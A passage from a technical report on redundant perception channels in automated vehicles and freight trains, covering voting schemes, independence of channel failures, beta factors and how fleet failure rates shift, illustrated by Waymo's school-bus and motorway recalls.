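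But the objection still applies at longer distances. With the settings in one example from Chow and colleagues, the checker rules out only obstacles wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles an hour. They acknowledge that this would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Engineers can require more points, but this makes the certificate larger and slower to check, and the sensor measures only so many points. Thin horizontal objects such as parking barriers can fall between the lidar's scan lines. The checker also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

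Lane markings are harder still, because a painted line is a social convention with no physical property that a sensor can measure directly. The certificate for lane markings contains the camera image and the proposed lane lines. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether the image has bright edges where they should be. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several wrong lane detections. It also rejected certificates when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 seconds, which Chow and colleagues consider too slow for a production car.

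Bansal and colleagues make the checker's task easier by requiring it to find obstacles but not recognise them, as in the braking-area check by Aniculaesei and colleagues. Their checker is a conventional algorithm that groups lidar points into obstacles and runs alongside a learned driving system, Baidu's Apollo. Engineers must list what the algorithm can do, what it guarantees and the conditions under which the guarantee holds. When those conditions no longer hold, the safety software has to restore them or deal with the loss. In a failure budget, time spent outside the conditions would count as an outage of the checker.

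Bansal and colleagues criticise certified control because it can act only after the main system has proposed an action, whereas their algorithm can report a missed obstacle before planning is finished. They also note that a fault in producing the certificate could stop a car even when the proposed action was safe. They concede that their own design may override the main system for a perception error that would not have affected how the car drove.

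Both replies seem convincing for obstacles that are already in the vehicle's path and that the sensor can resolve. Neither helps much with a pedestrian on the kerb who is about to step out. The lidar still shows a clear path, so only a prediction would give the vehicle a reason to slow down.

### Voting among channels

If no channel is simple enough to trust, engineers can let several complex ones vote. The voting rule determines how the vehicle trades safety against availability. Suppose three independent channels each miss real obstacles for one second an hour and report imaginary ones for one second an hour. The same reasoning as for two channels gives these rates.

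| The vehicle brakes when | It would miss a real obstacle | It brakes for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel reports an obstacle | Once in 4.3 million hours | 3 times an hour |
| At least two report one | Once in 600 hours | Once in 600 hours |
| All three report one | 3 times an hour | Once in 4.3 million hours |

Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025) gives the same factor of three for needless braking when any one sensor can trigger it. Three false stops an hour would make a car unusable and endanger anyone following closely. If two sensors must agree before the car brakes, it avoids this problem but misses obstacles thousands of times more often.

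BMW's engineers call two out of three a suitable compromise in many cases. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, they describe the methods behind the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In a deliberately simplified example, they test a camera, a lidar and a radar on 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. The sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. With a flat prior, they estimate the failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The vote fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

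p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Getting the same estimate by testing the whole system without looking inside would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss. Voting thus reduces the amount of testing a hundredfold, but only under the assumption that the three sensors fail independently.

Engineers can also back up the voting models as a group with a simpler channel. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a perception system in which several learned models vote first, and a separate path of simpler algorithms without machine learning serves as the backup.

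### Primary, guardian and fallback

Majority voting works only when channels can give the same answer. Three channels can vote on whether to brake, but they will rarely produce exactly the same lane position, and if they propose three different paths, there is no majority. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes Mobileye's solution, which is to give the three systems different jobs. The primary proposes an answer, such as the position of the lane, and the guardian only checks whether that answer is valid. If the guardian approves, the vehicle uses the primary's answer. Otherwise, it uses the fallback's.

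If each system is wrong with probability ε, and independently of the others, the combination can fail in three ways:

| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The primary is wrong and the guardian approves it | ε² |
| The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too | ε²(1 − ε) |
| The primary is right, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |

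The combination's total probability of error is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority of three. If each system is wrong in one case out of 1,000, the combination is wrong in about three out of a million. For a yes-or-no decision, the primary-guardian-fallback rule is identical to a majority vote. Mobileye's *Driving AI* gives the example of a camera as primary, radar as guardian and lidar as fallback. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them. If they disagree, the lidar result matches one of them, and the car follows that majority.

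Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz illustrate ε with a failure "in 1000 hours", which is a rate, not a probability. If each failure lasts one second, such a system is wrong for one second in every 3.6 million.

They also argue against training one network on all the sensors together. In an artificial example with two simple signals and one complicated one, training separate networks and taking a majority vote reduces the error to the order of ε². The joint network's error stays at ε for a very long time because it learns the simple signals and gets little benefit from the complicated one. The example supports separate channels, but it cannot show how large networks behave on real roads. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells such a design.

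Mobileye now bases its products on this approach. Its *Compound AI*, a company article from July 2025, describes a system built from specialised parts as the foundation for Chauffeur, which allows the driver to look away, and for the driverless Drive. According to Mobileye's product page, Chauffeur has two standalone sensing systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. The company's slides allow for an end-to-end network, but only as a redundant component with a low MTBF.

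### Kopetz's four-part design

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed a similar design in 2020, with a separate part to carry out the switch. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes how it works:

1. The primary and the fallback each produce a target speed and direction at regular intervals.
2. The monitor checks both outputs and reports its verdicts to the decision system.
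3. The decision system forwards the primary's output if the monitor has approved it, and otherwise the fallback's.
4. The steering, motor and brakes follow one output in each cycle.

The design allows the primary, the monitor and the fallback to fail in any way, including by sending nonsense. If one chip in the primary's computer breaks, engineers treat the whole computer as faulty. The decision system has stricter requirements, because if it could forward anything to the brakes, it would defeat the purpose of the other three. It consists of two units that can fail only in limited ways, for example because two processors run the same program in step and compare results. This is feasible because the decision system only selects an output and does not have to analyze the road.

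TTTech Auto examined the failure scenarios with a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events in a model, and reports that the architecture is safe. Such a check can show that no single failed unit brings down the system, but TTTech Auto's target of one system failure in 100 million hours depends on how often two units fail together, which the check cannot determine.

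The monitor is the hardest part to make good enough. Suppose the primary fails once in 100 hours and every outage lasts one second. By the overlap formula, a fallback that fails once in 560 hours would meet the target, which seems achievable. But to meet the same target, the monitor could miss only one primary failure in a million. With the monitor from the earlier motorway example, which misses 5% of failures, the vehicle would have an undetected failure every 2,000 hours, however reliable the fallback was.

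### Six detectors on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) works through a failure budget, from single detectors to a voted system, for freight trains that run without staff on ordinary railway lines at up to 120 km/h. The system may report a clear track when there is an obstacle on it once in ten million hours. The paper allows this rate on the grounds that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

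Gleirscher and colleagues start with a module of two camera-based detectors. One uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The module reports an obstacle if either detector does. Three such modules feed a voter, which brakes the train unless all three report a clear track. The researchers call this three-out-of-three voting, but an obstacle report from any one of the six detectors is enough to stop the train.

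In their worked example, each detector misses one obstacle in 25, and the train encounters an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. If the detectors fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. This report adds the row for two modules to their calculation.

| Design | Obstacles missed | Hours between misses |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 25 | 300 |
| One module (two detectors) | 1 in 625 | 7,500 |
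| Two modules | 1 in 390,625 | 4.7 million |
| Three modules | 1 in 244 million | 2.9 billion |

Two modules fall short of the target by a factor of about two, and three exceed it by a factor of almost 300. For the single module, Gleirscher and colleagues report a failure rate of 6 per 100,000 hours, but their inputs give 13 per 100,000. The error does not affect the final result, which they calculate directly from the probabilities.

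The budget counts encounters with obstacles, so it doesn't include outage lengths. In each encounter, a detector either finds the obstacle or misses it, however many frames it has. This makes the calculation easy and suits the data engineers can collect, since a few hundred obstacles are enough to measure a miss rate of one in 25. Detectors that each miss one obstacle in ten would still meet the target, with one failure in 12 million hours.

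Independence matters far more than the quality of each detector. If all six detectors share a blind spot for one obstacle in 830,000, it uses up the entire allowance. The miss rate in the example is an assumption based on published results for other systems. Gleirscher and colleagues propose statistical tests for independence and for blind spots. To search for blind spots, they would sort the images that a detector recognises into classes and draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared. They would then suppose that the detector always misses one further class, and continue drawing until that class would almost certainly have appeared. By the zero-failure rule, a class that makes up one obstacle in 830,000 would take about 2.5 million images.

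The study also does not estimate how often the train would stop needlessly, because it models only moments when there is an obstacle or the images are degraded. If each of the six detectors raised one false alarm in 100 hours, the train would brake needlessly about every 17 hours. This is less dangerous for a freight train than for a car, because railway signalling keeps the next train at a distance, while on a motorway another car may be close behind.

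## When may the failure rates of two channels be multiplied?

Engineers may multiply the failure probabilities of two channels if the channels fail independently, meaning that a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely. The overlap formula also requires independence. Separate sensors and development teams do not guarantee it, because some situations are hard for every channel.

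### The case for True Redundancy

Multiplying failure rates greatly reduces the testing needed. If a vehicle may overlook at most one obstacle in a million, the zero-failure rule requires about three million encounters to test the whole perception system. With two independent channels, each may overlook one obstacle in 1,000, and testing each channel takes about 3,000 encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent channels would reduce the number of labelled frames in their best case from 1.5 trillion to 52 million.

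Mobileye's argument for True Redundancy depends on this saving. Its camera channel and its radar-lidar channel each build a complete description of the surroundings. In its safety methodology, Mobileye gives the probability of missing a critical object as "the product of missing the object in each subsystem separately". Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) compares the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. To ensure each channel could drive alone, the company ran one test fleet without radar and lidar and another without cameras. It also uses different algorithms within a channel. For example, the camera channel finds vehicles both by their appearance in a single image and by triangulation between several cameras.

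Much of this case holds even if the channels are not fully independent. A car with two complete channels can keep driving when one fails, and darkness that blinds a camera does not affect a lidar, which supplies its own light. But the claim that the channels' failure rates can be multiplied is much stronger. Two phones usually crash because of their own software, whereas two perception channels observe the same road at the same moment.

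### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that separate developers write to the same specification. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of all the programs developers might write that would fail on x. Later researchers call this the difficulty of the input. If engineers pick two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

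P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product an engineer gets by assuming independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so the rate at which two programs fail together is higher than the product, even if their developers never communicated.

The same reasoning applies to two perception channels. Suppose each misses 1% of obstacles on average. If all conditions are equally hard, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose instead that each channel misses 0.1% of obstacles in ordinary conditions and 90.1% in a hard 1% of conditions. The average for each is still 1%:

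0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.901 = 0.01

But the probability that both miss is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.901² ≈ 0.0081

Both channels therefore miss the same obstacle about 0.8% of the time, about 80 times as often as we would expect from multiplying their overall failure rates. Almost all of these joint misses occur in the hard conditions. In this example the channels fail independently within each condition, so engineers could multiply the failure rates for each condition and add up the results, but only if they knew which conditions were hard.

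Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority votes. In one of their examples, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the voted system must fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed when difficulty varies between inputs as the example assumes. On any input that more than half of all possible programs get wrong, a vote among more programs is more likely to be wrong.

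Their theorem describes an average over possible pairs of programs. One particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs and so do better than the product. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to developers who deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

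P(both fail) = E[θ₁] · E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent channels would. Littlewood reached the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for redundant hardware whose failure probability varies with its environment.

This is the best theoretical support for combining a camera with radar and lidar. The table uses the same numbers as the example above and varies only how much the two channels' hard conditions overlap.

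| Hard conditions of the two channels | Both miss an obstacle | Compared with the product |
|---|---|---|
| None, all conditions equally hard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| The same 1% of driving | 1 in 120 | 81 times as often |
| One tenth in common | 1 in 1,200 | 8 times as often |
| Entirely different | 1 in 53,000 | one fifth as often |

If low sun makes only the camera fail and spray only the lidar, multiplying their failure rates overestimates how often both fail together. A small overlap in the conditions each finds hard is enough to make the product an underestimate. Channels that share only a tenth of their hard conditions miss obstacles together over 40 times as often as channels that share none. For majority votes among three channels, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods that engineers could verify in practice.

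### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

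Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and on two inputs eight versions failed. One pair of versions from different universities failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected by chance.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

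A second version still helped a great deal. From the published counts, an average version failed about 700 times in a million inputs, and an average pair failed together 13 times. Using a pair thus reduced failures by a factor of about 54, where independence would have given nearly 2,000. Knight and Leveson so do not reject the method, and they caution that their result comes from one small program. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the later research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) agree that diverse versions improve reliability but find no consensus on how much.

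### How strongly the errors of neural networks correlate

For neural networks, researchers often measure dependence by the correlation ρ between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both networks always fail together. If each network fails with the same small probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues show that

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

With p at one in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 makes joint failures about eleven times as frequent as the product predicts.

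The correlations they measured were much higher. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. Pairs trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Giving the two networks different architectures changed these values by no more than 0.01. Training them on separate halves of the images lowered the correlations to 0.58 and 0.66. In a third experiment, each network viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a crude imitation of different sensors, and the correlation fell to about 0.25.

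Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train two networks to make different mistakes. A mild penalty for shared errors improved the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to just below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that the two networks' errors coincided almost completely on the images they classified most confidently, even when they had learned from separate images. A monitor that relies on confidence would not flag these errors, and the second network would not correct them. Wrong labels in the test set may explain part of this overlap, because two networks that both recognise a mislabelled image correctly count as failing together.

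In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) compared a camera detector with a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They counted how many objects both detectors found, how many only one found, and how many neither found. The columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Correlation |
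|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

Joint misses are only about one and a half times as common as they would be if the two detectors' misses were independent, but this ratio can't be large when both detectors miss so many objects. If a correlation of 0.16 also held for two channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000, they would miss obstacles together about 160 times as often as the product of their miss rates. The correlation may not hold for such channels, because the test included every labelled object, even distant and hidden ones that don't endanger the car.

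The two sensors partly complement each other. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, since small objects return few lidar points. But both detectors missed the same 31.2% of all objects. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, point out that no voting rule can correct an error that all the detectors share. A network that merges the raw sensor data might still find some of these objects, because two signals that are too faint to detect separately can be enough when combined. Separate channels lose this possibility but are easier to test.

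### What two learned channels have in common

Shared training data is the most obvious common cause of failure, and the letter experiment suggests that training the channels on separate data helps more than changing the architecture. But separate datasets can have the same gaps. Two fleets may each record a million kilometres without passing an overturned lorry, and both networks may then fail to recognise one.

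Training labels can cause channels that use different sensors to fail together. Suppose engineers save money by labelling camera images with the objects that a lidar detected in the same scene. If the lidar misses low objects, such as a tyre on the road, the camera network learns to treat them as background. Both channels then miss the same objects, even though the camera network never receives lidar data.

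Weather can affect two channels at once even if they share no data or parts. Gleirscher and colleagues give the two detectors in each module of their freight train separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, with no communication between them. They still list fog, sandstorms and snow as an unavoidable common cause. They treat such weather as detectable and require independence only when it is absent, so the train needs another safe response when the images are degraded. Fog degrades radar less than cameras, which is a reason to mix sensor types, but heavy snow can impair both a camera and a lidar.

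A shared map can also cause both channels to fail together. Mobileye lists its detailed maps as a further way to make perception more reliable, but if both channels take a lane's position from the same map, roadworks that move the lane can cause errors in both. Some information is also available to only one kind of sensor. Neither radar nor lidar measures the colour of a traffic light, so a second channel built on them offers little protection if the camera channel mistakes red for green.

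Even two perfect perception channels would not protect against an error in a later stage that they share. Mobileye filters both channels' descriptions of the road through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so a wrong assumption in that model about how hard other cars brake would affect both channels.

### Budgeting with a beta factor

Engineers who budget for common causes in hardware often use a beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that disable the other channel as well. For two channels with the same failure rate λ and an average outage of d hours, the rate of joint failures is about

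βλ + 2(1 − β)²λ²d

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers failures that overlap by chance. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and each failure lasts one second on average.

| β | Hours between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 180 billion |
| 0.1% | 10 million |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 |

Once β reaches a tiny fraction of 1%, cases where both channels fail at once by chance add almost nothing to the joint failure rate. Halving both channels' failure rates then only halves the joint rate instead of quartering it. Engineers may gain more by removing a common cause, for instance by labelling the two training sets separately.

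β is hard to estimate. For conventional hardware, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist that scores factors such as physical separation and the use of different technologies, and gives values of up to about 10%. The checklist does not cover channels trained on the same images. Engineers can also estimate β by adding up the contributions of known causes. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and dense fog disables both once in 500,000 hours, fog alone contributes 2% to β.

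A third option is to measure β. Gottschalk and colleagues' formula has the same form as the beta-factor formula, so for rare failures the measured correlation can serve as β. The average pair of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had a β of about 2%, since 13 of 700 failures were joint. Cao and colleagues' detectors had a correlation of 16% at close range. But Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove individual faults more readily than common ones, so a β measured on immature channels may be too low for mature ones.

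Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single number could describe the dependence, because the probability of a shared error varies with the input. A β measured in a dry city would be misleading in a snowy one. A separate β for each kind of weather and road would be more defensible, though engineers would have to measure each one.

### Testing joint failures directly

Engineers can test for dependence by running both channels on the same obstacles and counting how often both miss. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a chi-squared test, which compares these counts with those expected if the channels were independent. For Cao and colleagues' totals, the test statistic is about 30,000, far above the 3.84 needed to reject independence at the usual 5% level.

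That figure overstates the evidence because nearby frames contain the same objects. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detectors, warns that there can be fewer independent samples than recorded sequences, since several sequences may come from the same drive. But even if only one object in 1,000 counted as independent, the statistic would be about 30 and the conclusion would stand.

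Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because with 1,000 independent obstacles the test has only an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06. In the freight-train example, a correlation of that size would make both detectors miss about one obstacle in 250, rather than the one in 625 expected if they were independent.

Demonstrating independence precisely enough to justify multiplication takes as much data as testing the whole system. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the vehicle may have one joint failure in ten million hours. Then β may be at most 0.1%. The zero-failure rule requires engineers to observe about 3,000 failures of one channel without the other failing at the same time. That takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the vehicle directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the statistics of the correlation coefficient. Butler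 and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that the arguments for independence are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

Mobileye's tens of thousands of hours may therefore be enough to validate each channel, but they cannot validate the product of the two failure rates. To support the weaker claim that β is below 10%, engineers need only about 30 failures of one channel without a joint failure, or 300,000 hours. They may then treat the pair as ten times as reliable as one channel. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise expect redundancy to reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten at the correlations they measured.

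Engineers can learn more from each hour of testing by concentrating on conditions they suspect are hard for both channels. In the example where 1% of conditions are hard, both channels miss 81% of the obstacles in those conditions, so ten encounters there would almost certainly reveal the problem. To convert the result into an overall failure rate, engineers still need to know how often the conditions occur.

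Joint misses are hard to find in a fleet's records because the channels agree. Engineers can sometimes find them by checking earlier frames against later ones. If both channels first report a stationary car at 40 metres, the car was almost certainly there a second earlier, when both missed it. Engineers can therefore search recordings for objects that appear late in both channels. This search finds joint misses that end in time to avoid a collision, but a miss that lasts until the collision appears only in the crash record.

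## Why do the failure statistics of learned systems change, and what can be done about it?

A failure rate measured this year may be wrong next year because engineers have replaced the software, the vehicles drive on different roads, or the traffic has changed. A failure process is stationary if its rate stays the same. All the test-hour calculations above assume a stationary process, and Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 is a good example of what happens when that assumption is false.

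### How a rate can change

In Pai's formula, the probability of failure is the sum of mark(x) · Pr(x) over all possible inputs, where mark(x) is 1 if the system gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is the probability of that input. The sum can therefore change when the system's answers change or when the probabilities of the inputs change.

Retraining changes which cases a network gets wrong, so a retrained network is a new component, even if it has the same name and a better average. Suppose the old version misses 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set and the new one misses 80, a fifth fewer. Of those 80, 30 may be pedestrians whom the old version found. If those 30 are mostly children near schools, the vehicle may have become more dangerous.

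Distribution shift, meaning any difference between the inputs a network meets in service and those on which engineers trained and tested it, changes the network's failure probabilities. Some shifts follow from a company's decisions, above all the decision to extend the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system may drive. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion to further parts of Northern and Southern California, together with a new vehicle, the Ojai (CPUC, 2026). The new areas change which scenes the network meets, and the new vehicle may also change how those scenes look to the sensors. Other shifts happen without any decision by the company, such as when school terms begin, snow falls or road crews start digging.

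A system's failure rate can also change without any new software, because the correct response to an input can change. If a state starts to require drivers on the far side of a divided road to stop for school buses, a planner that keeps driving will now be making an error where it was previously correct.

### Exposure alone can move an average

Suppose a vehicle fails once per million hours on ordinary roads and once per thousand hours in roadworks. Its overall failure rate depends on how much of its driving is in roadworks.

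| Share of driving in roadworks | Failures on ordinary roads, per million hours | Failures in roadworks, per million hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

Raising the share from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the overall failure rate by about five and a half and cuts the mean time between failures from 500,000 hours to 91,000, even though the software is the same and 99% of the driving is still on ordinary roads. Halving the failure rate on those roads would only reduce the overall rate from 11 to 10.5 failures per million hours.

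Accident counts change even more easily than rates. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The falling rate is better evidence than the rising count, but it is an average, so it would also fall if Waymo had added mostly easy miles.

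A new kind of road can expose a flaw that has been in the software for years. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo started carrying passengers on California motorways in November 2025. In its June 2026 recall filing with NHTSA, on vehicles entering motorway construction zones, Waymo lists affected equipment dating back to March 2022. A failure rate measured before the motorway service began would have shown little or no sign of the problem.

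### What remains after the known faults are fixed

Engineers repair the faults they have seen, and they see the frequent ones first. Suppose a release has five faults that each cause one failure per 10,000 hours and 500 faults that each cause one per ten million hours. Together they cause 550 failures per million hours, 500 of them from the five frequent faults. Fixing those five lowers the rate to 50 per million hours, an elevenfold improvement.

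The next improvement is much harder. At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet drives about 130,000 hours a week. A fleet of that size would have six or seven failures a week from the remaining faults. Almost every failure would be new to the engineers, because each fault would recur only about once every year and a half. Each repair would lower the failure rate by only 0.2%. An engineer who extended the curve from the first five repairs would predict far too low a rate, which is one reason Butler and Finelli refused to extrapolate from debugging.

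Waymo's recalls look like a sequence of this kind. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (2026), the June 2026 recall was its sixth. Earlier recalls concerned towed vehicles; low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles; stopped school buses; and flooded roads. But the recalls also include two failures that came back after a fix.

### School buses

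Waymo designed its vehicles to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had been in place for some time when the company released software on 20 August 2025 that used a different method to predict other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the new predictions meant that the software sometimes classified a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The vehicle then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

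Waymo's change to the prediction component thus caused the unchanged planning component to fail. A failure budget with separate entries for the two would have needed new figures for both.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first event Waymo traces to it was on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knows of 12 citations for this behaviour, from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

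Those 12 citations came in about seven weeks. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives NHTSA's estimate that the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles, or per 40,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. The vehicles failed more often than this, since the police do not see every failure. The event of 22 September, for example, brought no citation.

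The incidents continued after the correction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 by 5 December, and that the twentieth citation came after Waymo said it had solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as the agency is quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

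NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the correction proves less than it seems to, because the fleet drove much farther after the correction than it had with the faulty release. The faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks, or 16 million miles. Roughly 35 school weeks then passed before the query, and the fleet had grown. At an average of 3 million miles a week, that is 105 million miles, over six times as much driving. Even if the correction had removed 80% of the failures, most incidents would still have come after it.

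Waymo's reply suggests a smaller improvement in the months right after the correction. If nearly all the later incidents happened before the end of March, they occurred over about 14 school weeks, or 35 million miles at 2.5 million a week, which is only a little over twice the driving done with the faulty release. For most incidents to fall in this period, the rate can't have dropped by much more than half. This calculation is only a guide, because the mileages are rough and an incident may not lead to a citation.

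The evidence of improvement is stronger for the period since March. At the autumn 2025 rate, the fleet would have collected about 34 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and the query, even if it had not grown. It collected none, so the zero-failure rule puts the new rate at less than a tenth of the old one, assuming that police and school districts reported as readily as before.

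Some of the later incidents had a different cause from the first ones. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo's software correction could not have prevented this, because the failure occurred during recovery, when the assistant gave the wrong answer. If engineers combine both kinds of incident into one rate, they can't tell whether the correction worked.

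### Closed motorway lanes

The 13 incidents behind the June 2026 recall happened on only three days: one in Phoenix on 11 April, five there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In the May incidents, the vehicles drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted motorway driving after the Phoenix incidents, lifted the restriction once it had improved how its vehicles got information about closures, and imposed a new one after 18 May. It began installing corrected software on 16 June and returning to motorways on 25 June. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

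Of the eleven incidents in the autumn, eight took place between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, as Rivers reports. None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo vehicles from the state's motorways on 11 November. The department said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped driving on motorways in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed the second recall for closed lanes, while the remedy was still in development, as The Straits Times reports.

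Three incidents on one day look like a sign that something had changed. To test this, suppose the vehicles entered closed lanes independently and at a constant rate. Eight incidents in the 37 days up to 6 November give 0.216 a day. For a Poisson process, the probability of three or more on a given day is

1 − e^(−0.216) · (1 + 0.216 + 0.216²/2) ≈ 0.0014

or 0.14%. But nobody chose 9 November beforehand. It attracts attention because of the three incidents, and any other day with three would have done the same. The probability that at least one day in forty has three or more is about 6%. If the rate includes the last three incidents, so that there are 11 in 40 days, it is 11%. On these figures, a constant rate could well have produced the autumn's incidents.

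The dates are uncertain, however. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, dates an incident with three vehicles in a construction zone to 5 November. Either one of the dates is wrong or there were two such days. If incidents were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the chance of two days in forty with three or more incidents each would be below 1%, so a second such day would make those assumptions hard to believe.

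The spring incidents were almost certainly not independent. There were thirteen in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, or 0.34 a day, and seven of them happened on a single day. If incidents were independent at that rate, the chance of seven on at least one of the 38 days would be about one in 300,000. They probably clustered because all the vehicles ran the same software, so a flaw in the network was present in the whole fleet, whereas a worn relay disables only one car. When one vehicle could not cope with a closed lane, the next to arrive was likely to make the same mistake.

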